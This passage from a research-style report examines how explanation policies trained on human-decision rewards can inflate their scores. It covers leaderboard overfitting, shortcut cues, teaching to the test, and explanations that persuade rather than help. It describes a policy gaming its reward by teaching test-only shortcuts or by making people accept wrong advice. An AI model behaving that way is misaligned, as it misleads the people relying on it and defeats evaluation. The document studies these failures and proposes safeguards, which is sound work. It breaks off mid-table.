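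There are exceptions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a competition to detect the Higgs boson in simulated physics data, in which a team that tuned its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score placed first in the public stage but eighth in the final ranking. *MLE-bench* (2024), which scores AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, uses the private rankings because its developers found that submissions sometimes overfit to the public ones. But Roelofs and colleagues point out that a fall in rank is weak evidence of overfitting, since noise alone will reorder competitors with similar scores.

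The findings are less reassuring for small tests. Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had unusually large gaps between public and private scores. One of the five didn't split its test data randomly. The other four had small test sets. One had 90 public examples, two had 100 and 209 private examples, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as proof of overfitting, because small sets also produce large gaps by chance. They suggest using at least 10,000 test examples.

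Chatbot Arena is closer to an explanation test, since its scores come from people. Visitors to the site type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into a rating for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many variants in private and publish only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4.

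To measure the benefit of publishing only the best of several scores, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. With margins of error of about 20 points either way, two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average, so the 17-point gap is ordinary luck. A company that published only the higher score would have passed four competitors without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

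Singh and colleagues also simulated choosing the best of many variants. In their text they report a rise of about 50 points in the best score with 20 variants, but in their summary they give about 100 points with 10. Part of the rise is real improvement, because the simulated variants differ in quality and choosing the best one gives a better model. Only the experiment with identical copies isolates the effect of luck. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the site.

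Visitors to Chatbot Arena bring their own questions, so this luck did not come from reusing a fixed test. Selection inflation arises whenever the same score is used to pick the winner and then published, even if every question is new.

### Why explanation tests may do worse

Explanation tests are far smaller than the tests that held up well. Evaluating a single policy on 10,000 items, with four human decisions per item, would take 40,000 decisions. Shu and colleagues' volunteers took four months to make 21,263, so at that pace one evaluation would last over seven months. A developer will probably use a few hundred items at most, which inflates scores by several points with 100 candidates.

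The gains from explanations are also smaller than the gains on ImageNet. Accuracy on the original ImageNet pictures rose from 56.5% for the oldest neural network that Recht and colleagues tested to 82.9% for the best one, so an error of a point or two makes little difference. Explanations often improve people's scores by only a few points, about as much as luck can add to the winner's score on a 40-item test.

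A training algorithm also searches more intensively than a human competitor. Among the Kaggle competitions scored by accuracy, the busiest received about 35,000 submissions in total, and each submission received one overall score. HD-RL's algorithm scored eight explanations for each of 1,130 texts, which gave it about 9,000 scores in a single pass through the data. Each score measured how well a particular wording worked on a particular text.

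On the other hand, the policies from one training run are much alike, so choosing between them inflates the score less. The same may be true on Kaggle, where many competitors build on the same standard software. The table above assumes independent policies, so it overstates the risk for near-copies. Yang and Chen's corrections don't apply to training, because they exclude candidates generated in response to feedback from the test, and training generates all its candidates that way.

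### Fresh items and sealed sets

The simplest remedy is to choose a policy with one set of items and measure it with another. The winner of the 100 equal policies would score 7.9 points too high on the first 40 items. On 40 new items, its score would be accurate on average, though it would still have a standard error of 3.2 points. If the developer then adjusts the policy because of the second score, the second set has also influenced a choice, so the next measurement needs a third set.

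With rotation, the developer does this every round, drawing new items from a large supply, testing the current candidates on them and then retiring the items. Maintaining the supply is the main expense, because every item needs a known correct answer and new decisions from people. Old Reddit posts that certainly came from humans are plentiful, but medical cases with a confirmed diagnosis are harder to find. A simulated recipient can make the decisions at little cost, so only the labeled items remain scarce.

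Rotation also makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. Recht and colleagues tried to follow the original procedure exactly when they built a new ImageNet test set, but accuracy still fell by more than ten points. A developer can correct for this by keeping one policy unchanged, never selecting on its score, and testing it in every round. Suppose the tuned policy scores 70% on the old items and 60% on the new ones, while the unchanged policy falls from 58% to 54%. Four of the ten points seem to come from harder items, and the other six from luck and adaptation to the old items. With 40 items in each round, even those six points could be noise. The unchanged policy also needs its own recipients in every round.

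A developer can also use more items without asking anyone to make more decisions. Judd and colleagues give the example of 30 participants who each respond to 15 items, for 450 responses in total. If all 30 see the same 15 items, the standard deviation of 20 points across items would by itself produce a standard error of 5.2 points. This falls to 3.0 points if three groups of ten each see a separate set of 15 items, and to 0.9 if every participant sees a separate set. The last design needs 450 labeled items, and Judd and colleagues recommend the grouped design when that many aren't available.

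Some item banks are too small to retire each item after one use. Computerized adaptive exams, which pick each question based on the candidate's earlier answers, have a similar problem. Without a limit, the software would keep picking the same few informative questions, and candidates could learn them in advance. Designers can therefore cap the share of candidates who see any one question, so that the software sometimes uses its next-best choice instead. For explanations, the cap would limit the share of training or selection rounds that may use an item. If each round needs 40 items and no item may appear in more than a fifth of the rounds, the bank must hold at least 200. The cap slows adaptation to the bank but does not stop it, since a long training run will eventually use every item many times.

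A sealed set, which the developer scores only once, after all choices are final, is stricter than any of these measures. Kaggle's private scores work this way. The score is uninflated as long as nobody acts on it and then tests again on the same items, so a developer who dislikes the result can't reuse them. Sealed items also can't be used for training in the meantime, which gives developers a reason to keep the set small. *MS MARCO* (2021), a benchmark for search engines, shows how a small set can make results hard to interpret. Its public test has 5,793 queries, and its organizers checked for overfitting with a private set of 45. The leading system on the public test came third or fourth on the private one, depending on the measure, but its rank varied so much with the choice of queries that the drop could easily be noise.

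Whichever set a developer uses, a record of every policy scored on it takes almost no effort to keep and lets readers calculate how large a lead to expect from luck. Singh and colleagues ask Chatbot Arena to publish all scores, including those of private variants, and to set a fixed limit on how many variants each company can test privately, for instance three at a time.

### Limiting what a fixed test reveals

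Computer scientists have designed ways to keep using one test set by limiting the feedback it gives. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a scoreboard that reports a competitor's new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Suppose the margin is three points and the developer's best explanation policy so far has scored 62%. The scoreboard would report a new score of 66%, but if the new policy scored 64%, it would still show 62% and the developer would not find out about the slight improvement. This prevents the developer from building on small gains that come from luck.

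The Ladder also hides real gains smaller than the margin, though this hardly matters when the test is large. Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions and 3,600 public test examples, and the rankings were very close to Kaggle's. But the public scores in that competition hadn't been inflated, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does little harm and is weaker evidence that it prevents inflation. On a 40-item test, the margin would have to be around eight points to screen out the luck of 100 independent policies, and most real improvements would be smaller than that.

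*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes another weakness of the Ladder, which lets competitors overfit it severely when the sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates how many test examples are enough to guarantee that the leaderboard's error stays below $\epsilon$. The number grows as $M/\epsilon^3$, where $M is the number of accounts that a competitor holds. Without constants and logarithms, this formula gives about 8,000 examples for one account and 80,000 for ten when $\epsilon$ is five percentage points. A developer who starts ten training runs and tracks the best score of each separately is like a competitor with ten accounts.

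*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the reusable holdout, a method that uses a training set the developer can examine freely and a holdout set that only a program can read. When the developer asks how well a policy does, the program compares the policy's average scores on the two sets. If the scores roughly agree, the program returns the training score, so the developer learns only that the holdout score is close to it. If they differ by more than a threshold, the policy has probably overfitted, and the program returns the holdout score with some random noise added. Each time it returns a holdout score, it uses up part of a budget, and it stops answering when the budget runs out.

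The noise prevents the developer from working out how any single holdout item affected the answer, and with few items it has to be very large. Dwork and colleagues measure the influence of one item by $2B/(\sigma n)$, where $B$ is the budget, $\sigma$ the amount of noise and $n$ the number of holdout items. A value of 0.1 means that changing one item alters the probability of any set of answers by at most about 10%. With 10,000 items and a budget of ten corrections, two percentage points of noise give that value. With 40 items it would take 500 points, on a 0 to 100 scale. This guarantee covers the worst case, and a developer who isn't trying to extract the holdout could manage with less noise. Still, *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size, so halving the holdout cuts that number to a quarter.

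Both methods suit a developer who has thousands of items and wants to keep reusing them. For explanation tests with a few dozen or a few hundred items, it is better to use fresh items for each choice and a sealed set for the final score. This approach has simpler guarantees and doesn't depend on hiding information from the person who runs the test.

### What new items from the same source leave in place

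Testing on fresh items can show whether a policy has fitted particular cases, but not whether it has fitted something that all the cases share by accident. In the HD-RL experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote every AI post from a single rewriting prompt. If that model and prompt tend to produce neatly organized requests, a policy can learn to point them out, and its recipients will do just as well on a thousand new posts made the same way. They might do no better than chance with another AI writer whose requests are untidy. In the variance formula, adding items shrinks $\sigma_I^2/n$ towards zero, but the measured gain then settles on the average for that source of items, which may differ from the average where people will use the explanations. Teachers who coach pupils for a school exam can exploit the same kind of regularity, even though the questions change every year.

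Chatbot Arena had this weakness in 2025 even though visitors constantly supplied new questions. Companies with models on the site collect the questions that visitors send to those models, so entering more variants gets them more questions. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of this data and tested them on ArenaHard, a separate set of questions from the same site. Increasing the share of Arena data in the training mix from 0% to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

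## Teaching rules of thumb that hold only on the test

Suppose the fatty meals in a food test mostly come from restaurants and the lean ones from home kitchens. An explanation that tells people to look for restaurant crockery will help them answer correctly on the test and on any number of new photographs from the same collection, but it will mislead them when a restaurant serves a salad. "Look for restaurant crockery" is a *shortcut rule*, a rule of thumb that gives right answers on the test items because of an accidental regularity in them.

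Most of the evidence below comes from schools that rewarded or judged teachers by test scores. It shows what people teach in a related setting, but it does not test trained AI explanations.

### Why the reward favors a shortcut

A decision-accuracy reward is given for right answers, however recipients reached them. Cheese adds fat to a plate, while restaurant crockery only appears alongside fat in these photographs, but a correct "yes" earns 1 whichever cue the recipient used. A cue can be worth teaching even if it doesn't cause the answer. Fat produces a greasy sheen in any kitchen, so the sheen still indicates fat in other photographs, even though it doesn't make food fatty. The usefulness of the crockery cue depends on how somebody put the test together.

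Suppose people who use the shortcut are right on 90% of ordinary items but only 10% of *cue-reversed items*, where the cue points to the wrong answer. People who use a sound method, such as estimating the fat in each visible ingredient, are right on 75% of both. If a share $r$ of the test items are cue-reversed, the accuracy of the shortcut is

$$0.9(1-r)+0.1r = 0.9-0.8r.$$

This equals 0.75 when $r$ is 0.1875, so teaching the shortcut earns a higher reward until reversed items exceed about 19% of the test. On a 40-item test, it still does with seven restaurant salads. If the cue is reversed on half the plates people see later, those who use the shortcut will do no better than chance.

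The calculation assumes that both rules are equally easy to teach, which favors the sound method. Suppose a short explanation teaches the shortcut to 95% of recipients but the sound method to only half, and everyone else guesses. Explaining the sound method then produces 62.5% accuracy, and explaining the shortcut gives higher accuracy until reversed items exceed about 34%. A length penalty like HD-RL's also favors the shortcut, since a cue usually takes fewer words to explain than a method.

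HD-RL's logarithmic reward instead discourages the shortcut, because it heavily penalizes low predicted accuracy. If a simulated recipient predicts 90% accuracy with the shortcut on ordinary items, 10% on reversed items, and 75% with the sound method on both, the shortcut loses its advantage once about 8% of the items are reversed. But this protection works only if the training set includes some reversed items and the simulated recipient predicts that people will fail on them.

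Teaching the shortcut isn't always a mistake. If only 5% of later cases reverse the cue, people who use it will be right 86% of the time, much more often than people who use the sound method. But they will get nine out of ten reversed cases wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for plates of food, but not if the reversed cases are patients whose illness looks unusual.

HD-RL's hints could contain shortcuts of this kind, since a single model and prompt produced all its AI-written posts. One instruction in that prompt removed several well-known signs of AI writing, which shows how easily a cue can disappear. The title of the hotel-review study *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* contains another likely example. Learning that the word "Chicago" points to a fake review would do little to help someone judge reviews of hotels in Boston.

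### Schools that taught to the test

In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt both the number and the process it is supposed to monitor. Teaching to the test is the standard example of Campbell's law. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied teaching to the test with a randomized trial in 100 primary schools in western Kenya. In 1998 and 1999, a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers of grades 4 to 8 in 50 of the schools if their school did well in the district exams. The prizes included suits and tea sets and were worth 21% to 43% of a typical month's salary.

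By the second year, the program schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others on the formula that determined the prizes. (A gain of 0.1 would move an average pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile.) Most of this gain came from more pupils taking the exams rather than from better answers. To stop schools from getting rid of weak pupils, the formula gave anyone who missed an exam a very low mark, averaging about 13 out of 100 across subjects, while the average mark in the exams was 38. Turning an absentee into an average exam-taker therefore added 25 marks, or about two standard deviations. The share of pupils who took the exams rose by seven percentage points, though the dropout rate did not fall. Multiplying two standard deviations by seven percentage points gives 0.14, about two-thirds of the gain.

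The remaining third came from higher marks. Pupils in the program schools scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher on the district exams in the second year, though this estimate is only marginally significant. The charity also gave pupils its own exams, which didn't affect the prizes. In the first year, these were multiple-choice, like almost all the district exams, and the gain on both was around 0.05 standard deviations. In the second year, the charity's exams mostly asked pupils to fill in blanks, and the gain on them was close to zero. It looks as if the teaching helped pupils only with multiple-choice questions, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the second-year gains on the two kinds of exam differed.

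A comparison within the charity's second-year English exam is more direct. The exam had 20 easy questions followed by 74 harder ones, of which 4 were multiple-choice and 70 were fill-in-the-blank. The program raised the chance of a correct answer by 3.6 percentage points on the 4 multiple-choice questions and by 2.2 points on the 70 others, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that pupils had learned test-taking techniques. For example, teachers in exam-preparation sessions tell pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank, which is good advice for that format but has no use outside tests. However, with so few multiple-choice questions, a different four might have produced a different gap.

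The teachers' behavior fits this interpretation. Program schools held more preparation sessions, but their teachers were absent about as often as those in the comparison schools, roughly a fifth of the time. Three quarters of the teachers interviewed said they were setting more homework, but pupils' reports showed no difference from the comparison schools. The gain on the prize formula disappeared in the year after the prizes ended. Glewwe and colleagues say they can't rule out moderate gains in broader learning, or that a permanent program would have worked better.

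Chicago's public schools introduced an accountability policy in 1996–97 that held back low-scoring pupils and put their schools on probation. In *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, Jacob (2005) found that math and reading scores then rose sharply compared with both the district's earlier trend and other large midwestern districts. But younger pupils did no better on a state exam that carried no such consequences. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggests that the gains came from test-specific skills and from pupils trying harder. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education and shifted effort away from science and social studies. Unlike the Kenyan study, this one had no random assignment, so its findings depend more on the comparison with other districts.

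### An old test given again

The Kenyan and Chicago results show that gains can be limited to the rewarded exam. They don't show whether pupils had learned particular questions or the general style of the test, which matters for choosing a remedy. An older American study distinguishes between these two possibilities.

According to *Source of Lake Wobegon*, the West Virginia physician John Jacob Cannell published a study of American achievement tests in 1987 after his own state's scores surprised him. He claimed that almost every state was reporting itself above average. After the scandal over these suspiciously good results, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) looked for a way to measure how much of a district's apparent success would carry over to a different test, in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*.

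They found a large, poor urban district that had used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and a different one since then. In 1990, they gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The scores below are grade equivalents for the typical school. A score of 3.7 means the seventh month of third grade, the national median at the time of year when the district tested.

| Subject | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
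|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 4.25 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

In math, the district's own results suggested a recovery. The typical school's score dropped to 3.7 when the new test arrived, partly because the test was unfamiliar and had a tougher national scale, and climbed back to 4.3 by 1990. But on the old test, pupils were by then about four months behind the pupils of 1986. After correcting for the old test's scale, which was seven years out of date, Koretz and colleagues put the typical school six months lower on the old test than on the new one. Among pupils who took both tests, the median was at the 67th percentile on the new test and the 51st on the old.

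The pattern in reading was less clear. Scores on the new test hardly rose after the initial drop, and by 1990 the typical school did about as well on the old test as on the new one. This is roughly what we would expect if schools had found little to coach, although the old reading test still showed a four-month decline since 1986.

About 135 pupils also took a second version of the new test, which had different questions but the same design. Their scores were within one month of their official results. This suggests that pupils made an effort even though the test had no consequences, and that teachers weren't drilling particular questions, although the extra practice could have hidden a small drop. What the pupils had learned seems to have worked on any questions written to the new test's pattern, but much less well on another test of the same subject. Replacing the questions with new ones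 from the same source would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Finally, the researchers wrote a math test and a reading test covering the same content as the new test but with other kinds of questions, some of them open-ended. Pupils scored 15 percentile points lower in math and 7 lower in reading. Open-ended questions are harder, so Koretz and colleagues had set the scale using pupils from two other districts, neither of which was under pressure to prepare its pupils for the new test. The difficulty of the format shouldn't, then, explain the gap.

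The study still covers a single grade in one district, and the work is hard to check because the researchers promised not to identify the district or its tests. Schools also weren't assigned to tests at random. Some of the drop in scores on the old test may reflect a sensible change in what teachers covered. If a class spends longer on fractions because they are on the new test, its students have learned fractions, even if the old test doesn't measure that.

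### Andhra Pradesh, where the gains carried over

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011), which randomly assigned 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India, to three equal groups. Teachers in one group could earn bonuses for the whole school's improvement, teachers in another could earn them for their own pupils' improvement, and teachers in the third got no bonuses. Each percentage point of average improvement was worth 500 rupees, beyond a threshold of five points in the first year. The researchers set the average bonus at around 3% of a typical teacher's annual salary. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in math and 0.17 in language.

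Coaching doesn't easily explain these gains. In the second year, the bonus schools' lead was 4.3 percentage points on questions that had appeared in earlier tests and 3.9 points on questions that hadn't. The lead was also about the same on multiple-choice questions as on others. Gains on "mechanical" questions, which followed the textbook format, did not differ significantly from gains on "conceptual" questions, which tested the same knowledge in an unfamiliar way. Pupils also improved in subjects that earned no bonus, by 0.11 standard deviations in science and 0.18 in social studies. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011), a later working draft, reports gains of 0.54 standard deviations in math and 0.35 in language after five years of primary school for pupils in the schools with individual bonuses.

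The rewarded tests were quite different from those in Kenya. Only 22% to 28% of the math questions and 32% to 43% of the language questions were multiple-choice. Pupils almost never saw the same question twice. About 30% of the questions were conceptual, and these counted towards the bonus. So the gains on conceptual questions show that teachers can improve understanding when it counts towards the bonus, but they don't show that understanding will improve when it isn't tested.

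Science and social studies are a better test of that, because teachers earned no bonus for improving scores in them. Muralidharan and Sundararaman attribute the gains in these subjects to the improvement in math and especially language, and a child who reads better will probably understand a science question better too. Glewwe and colleagues, commenting on an earlier version of the study, are less sure, because some of the questions were multiple-choice and skills from exam-preparation sessions might have helped in other subjects too. They also suggest that individual bonuses may encourage deeper teaching than school-wide prizes do. In India, individual bonuses produced a gain of 0.28 after two years, and group bonuses produced a gain of 0.15.

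Muralidharan and Sundararaman offer a simple model of when paying for scores helps. A teacher spends $t_1$ hours on good teaching and $t_2$ hours on coaching for the test. Leaving out random noise, pupils' learning $H$ and their test score $P$ are

$$H=f_1t_1+f_2t_2,\qquad P=g_1t_1+g_2t_2.$$

Suppose an hour of good teaching adds 3 units of learning and 2 of score, while an hour of coaching adds 1 unit of learning and 3 of score. A diligent teacher who switches ten hours from good teaching to coaching raises the score from 20 to 30 but cuts learning from 30 to 10. But a teacher who goes from two hours of good teaching to ten hours of coaching raises learning from 6 to 10. So the bonus can increase learning even if teachers respond in the worst way, by only coaching. On any given day, a quarter of Indian primary teachers were absent and fewer than half were teaching, so many teachers had room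 to work harder. Coaching may also differ less from good teaching in India, where exams are central to schooling.

### How far an AI explainer resembles a teacher

The Indian result depends partly on teachers having unused effort, and a trained explainer has no equivalent. The recipient's attention is limited, so teaching a shortcut usually displaces something better. Still, an explanation policy may start out explaining almost nothing useful, and early training could then improve its explanations in every way before it begins to raise the score by making them less sound.

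A teacher also knows the difference between fractions and exam technique, and may care about it. Nothing in HD-RL's reward or penalties plays this role. A policy is also likely to learn quickly what earns reward. The Kenyan schools' gain on the prize formula grew from 0.13 in the first year to 0.22 in the second, and some teachers apparently didn't realize until the first prize ceremony that absent pupils counted against them. HD-RL's algorithm, by contrast, received a score for every explanation it tried.

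In other respects the comparison is too pessimistic. Teachers can only prepare pupils before the exam, whereas an explanation policy reads each item and writes a hint for it. If it recognizes a salad on a restaurant plate, it can mention the lettuce and leave out the crockery. The reversed crockery cue then won't mislead a recipient who always has the AI available. Recipients can still go wrong if a cue misleads the policy too, or if they pick up the rule from a hundred explanations and later decide alone. To tell these problems apart, a developer would need to test recipients on reversed items with and without explanations.

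Pupils must also remember what they learned for weeks or months, while a recipient needs to follow a hint for only a few seconds. The fading of the Kenyan gains is therefore more relevant to explanations meant to train people, and is poor evidence about explanations that people will always have in front of them.

### Reversing the cue

A developer who suspects a cue can add test items that reverse it. For the food task, the developer might photograph salads on restaurant plates and fried food on kitchen ones. For AI-written text, they might prompt a model for untidy posts and collect neat ones written by people. In the example above, the sound method becomes more accurate than the shortcut once these items exceed 19% of the test. If half the items reverse the cue, the shortcut's accuracy falls to 50%. Items that lack the cue are less effective. If people guess on them, these items must exceed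 37.5% of the test before the sound method is more accurate.

Developers can reverse only the cues they have noticed. Once relying on the crockery no longer raises the reward, training may produce a policy that relies on the lighting instead. Reversing a cue too often can also do harm. If crockery gives the right answer in 95% of the cases people will face, a test that reverses it half the time will steer the policy from a rule that would have been right 86% of the time to one that is right 75% of the time. The developer has to judge, without help from the reward, which regularities are accidents of the test and which will last.

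### Audit items inside the test

Examiners can guard against cues they haven't identified by including *audit items* in an exam. These cover the same content as the ordinary questions, but in a form teachers couldn't have prepared for, and they don't count towards anyone's reward. If the teaching was sound, marks should rise on both kinds of question. The charity's English exam in Kenya worked in much this way, with multiple-choice questions alongside fill-in-the-blank ones. Mixing the two kinds also removes the worry about motivation, because pupils can't save their effort for the questions that count.

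For explanations, audit items might be photographs from other cameras and kitchens, or posts by another AI writer. Suppose people given the untrained policy's explanations get 55% of ordinary items and 52% of audit items right. After training, the figures are 70% and 56%. The gain is 15 points on ordinary items and 4 on audit items, so 11 points did not carry over. Comparing gains allows for the audit items having been harder before training, much as Koretz and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of open-ended questions.

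An audit needs enough items to tell a real shortfall from chance. If the gain varies across items with a standard deviation of 20 points, as assumed earlier, then with 400 ordinary items and 40 audit items the difference between the two average gains has a standard error of 3.3 points. That is before counting any noise from recipients. A shortfall of 11 points would stand out, but one of 5 points could easily be chance. The four hard multiple-choice questions in the Kenyan exam were far too few by this standard.

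Like any held-out items, audit items need replacing once they have influenced a choice. The replacements should preferably differ in form from earlier items, because a form reused every round becomes another pattern to fit.

### Ranking instead of scoring

Examiners keep a test's format fixed partly because changing it makes scores hard to compare from one round to the next, but a fixed format makes coaching worthwhile. A scheme that economists call *pay for percentile* avoids this problem by using only ranks. It compares each pupil with pupils elsewhere who started at the same level, and pays the teacher according to the share of them that the pupil outperforms. Because everyone in a comparison takes the same test, examiners can change the questions and the format every year without putting the scores on a common scale.

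A developer could do something similar by pairing recipients who are equally accurate without help. The two members of each pair would judge the same new items with explanations from different policies, and each policy's reward would be the share of pairs in which its recipient did better. The developer could then switch from restaurant photographs to canteen photographs between rounds without working out how much harder the new ones were.

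However, ranking does nothing to stop a shortcut from working within a round. On 20 items with no reversed cues, a recipient who is right 90% of the time will beat one who is right 75% of the time in about nine pairs out of ten, counting ties as half. Ranking helps only by leaving the developer free to change the test, so a developer who keeps using the same kind of item gains very little. *Pay by Design* points out that even in schools, there is little evidence on whether theoretically appealing pay schemes outperform simpler ones in practice.

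## Tuning explanations to the mix of cases in the test

Even without misleading cues, a test can reward the wrong explanations if the AI is right more often on the test than in later use. When the AI rarely errs on the test, explanations can earn a high reward by persuading people to follow it every time, and those people will do badly wherever it errs more. Explanations can also earn reward by nudging people towards whichever answer is correct more often on the test.

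Of the explanations discussed below, only HD-RL's were trained on human decisions, and its test used a single mix of cases. The other experiments show how people respond to explanations and to changes in the cases, but not how training on those responses would change the explanations.

### Persuading people or helping them choose

When there are two possible answers, a recipient decides correctly by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice. Let $p$ be the AI's accuracy, $a$ the share of right advice that recipients accept, and $b$ the share of wrong advice that they reject. Then

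$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)\,b.$$

Suppose one policy's explanations always persuade recipients, so $a=1$, $b=0$ and accuracy equals $p$. With another policy's explanations, recipients accept 85% of right advice and reject 70% of wrong advice.

| AI's accuracy | Always persuasive | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 77.5% |
| 70% | 70.0% | 80.5% |
| 85% | 85.0% | 82.8% |
| 95% | 95.0% | 84.3% |

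The two policies tie when the AI is right about 82% of the time. Above that, the selective policy's recipients lose more by rejecting correct advice than they gain by catching mistakes. A developer who tests at 85% will pick the persuasive policy, and if the AI's accuracy later falls to 50%, recipients will be right no more than half the time.

Training can make explanations more persuasive in small steps. Suppose a more insistent tone raises people's acceptance of both right and wrong advice by one percentage point. If the AI is right in a fraction $p$ of cases, accuracy changes by $2p-1$ points. At $p=0.85$ that is a gain of 0.7 points, even though people are no better at telling good advice from bad. The gain falls to zero only when the AI is right half the time.

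HD-RL's hints never state a verdict, but the formula still applies if their wording favors one answer. As calculated earlier, people would reach about 64% accuracy if the hints favored the correct answer on 85.7% of posts and people followed them 69% of the time. If the hints favored the correct answer on only 60% of posts from another AI writer, the same people, following them at the same rate, would be right only 54% of the time.

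### When one answer is more common

The decisions that Shu and colleagues collected before training show how much the mix of human-written and AI-written posts can affect accuracy. People who saw GPT-5.4's explanations correctly judged about 66% of the human-written posts and 37% of the AI-written ones. With Gemini 3.1's explanations, the figures were 56% and 47%. If half the posts are AI-written, accuracy averages 51.5% with either model's explanations.

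If 95% of the posts were human-written, GPT-5.4's explanations would score about 65% and Gemini's about 56%. But people could barely tell the two kinds of post apart with either set. GPT-5.4's explanations simply led more people to answer "human", whoever had written the post. (The two models did not explain exactly the same posts, which may account for some of the difference.)

A policy that reads each post before writing its hints gains nothing by leaning the same way every time. The mix matters most for posts the policy can't classify confidently. Suppose a certain chatty style is twice as common among AI-written posts as among human ones. If half of all posts are AI-written, two in three chatty posts are AI-written, and hints that point to an AI author earn more reward. If only 5% of all posts are AI-written, fewer than one in ten chatty posts are AI-written, and hints that point to a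 human author earn more. Training on one mix therefore teaches the policy a lean that may be wrong for another mix.

HD-RL was trained and tested on an even mix of human-written and AI-written posts. People who saw its explanations correctly classified 66.6% of the human-written posts and 60.7% of the AI-written ones. If they had the same accuracy on each type in a set of 1,000 posts, of which 50 were AI-written, they would catch about 30 of the 50 but also label about 317 of the 950 human-written posts as AI-written. Only 9% of the posts they flagged would be AI-written, compared with 65% on the even mix. A moderator who deleted every flagged post would remove about ten human-written posts for each AI-written one.

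This would not show up in accuracy, which would rise from 63.7% to 66.3% because these recipients judge human-written posts better than AI-written ones. Hints that made everyone answer "human" would be 95% accurate without catching any AI-written posts. For half of the flagged posts to be AI-written, recipients would have to flag about 3% of human-written posts instead of 33%.

HD-RL had the highest estimated accuracy on both kinds of post, so it would stay ahead of the other three policies at any mix of the two if people's behavior did not change. But with 5% AI-written posts, its lead over the runner-up would shrink from 8.6 points to 5.2. Almost all of the remaining lead would come from human-written posts, where its advantage could be due to chance.

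People's behavior would probably change with the mix, though. The volunteers who supplied the training decisions got feedback on an even mix. If only one post in twenty were AI-written, people given the same feedback might soon become less suspicious, and would then make fewer false accusations but miss more AI-written posts. The average volunteer judged only 8.7 posts, which left little time to learn any proportion, but HD-RL's simulated recipient still learned from people who had seen the even mix. Giving less weight to its predictions for AI-written posts would not show how people used to a different mix decide.

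### How explanations change what people accept

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments that measured how often 1,626 online workers accepted right and wrong advice from an AI. The workers judged whether beer reviews or Amazon book reviews were positive, or answered LSAT questions. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, at 84% on each set of 50 reviews and 65% on 20 LSAT questions. Some workers saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanations highlighted influential words or phrases. For the LSAT, they were short arguments that one of the researchers wrote or adapted from a preparation book.

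On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the words that influenced that answer were also highlighted. The last two figures do not differ significantly, and on the other tasks, too, adding explanations brought no significant gain over showing the AI's answer and confidence. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining only the AI's chosen answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Because the AI gave 42 right answers and 8 wrong ones, a reward based on these tests would give more weight to a one-point gain in accuracy on the right answers than to a five-point loss on the wrong ones.

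The exception was the book reviews, where highlighting the words behind the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. People working alone correctly judged most of the reviews that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants, who saw the correct answer after each review, noticed these obvious mistakes and relied on the AI less. If so, the share of wrong advice that people reject depends on both which mistakes the AI makes and how many.

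An LSAT question has four options, so people who reject the AI's wrong answer can still pick another wrong one. For such tasks, $b$ has to be the share of wrong advice that people replace with the correct answer.

The formula may also explain why the language-model explanations in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* increased reliance but not average accuracy. People may have gained about as much accuracy from accepting more right advice as they lost from accepting more wrong advice.

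### How people respond to unfamiliar cases

The calculation with 5% AI-written posts changes how common each kind of post is, but assumes each kind looks the same as before. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University call this *prior probability shift*. They distinguish it from *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each answer for a given input does not. Covariate shift might occur when an AI trained on older defendants starts advising on younger ones. People may also accept its advice more or less often than before, so the old values of $a$ and $b$ may not apply.

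Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this with three tasks and 1,296 online workers per task. Workers predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or identified someone's profession from a short biography. The researchers trained the AI on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the task, or on biographies of at least 281 characters. Each worker then judged ten cases like those and ten with younger defendants or shorter biographies. One group worked without AI help, and the other five saw highlights or an interactive explanation, some only during a short training phase.

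| Task | AI alone, familiar cases | AI alone, unfamiliar cases | People alone, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
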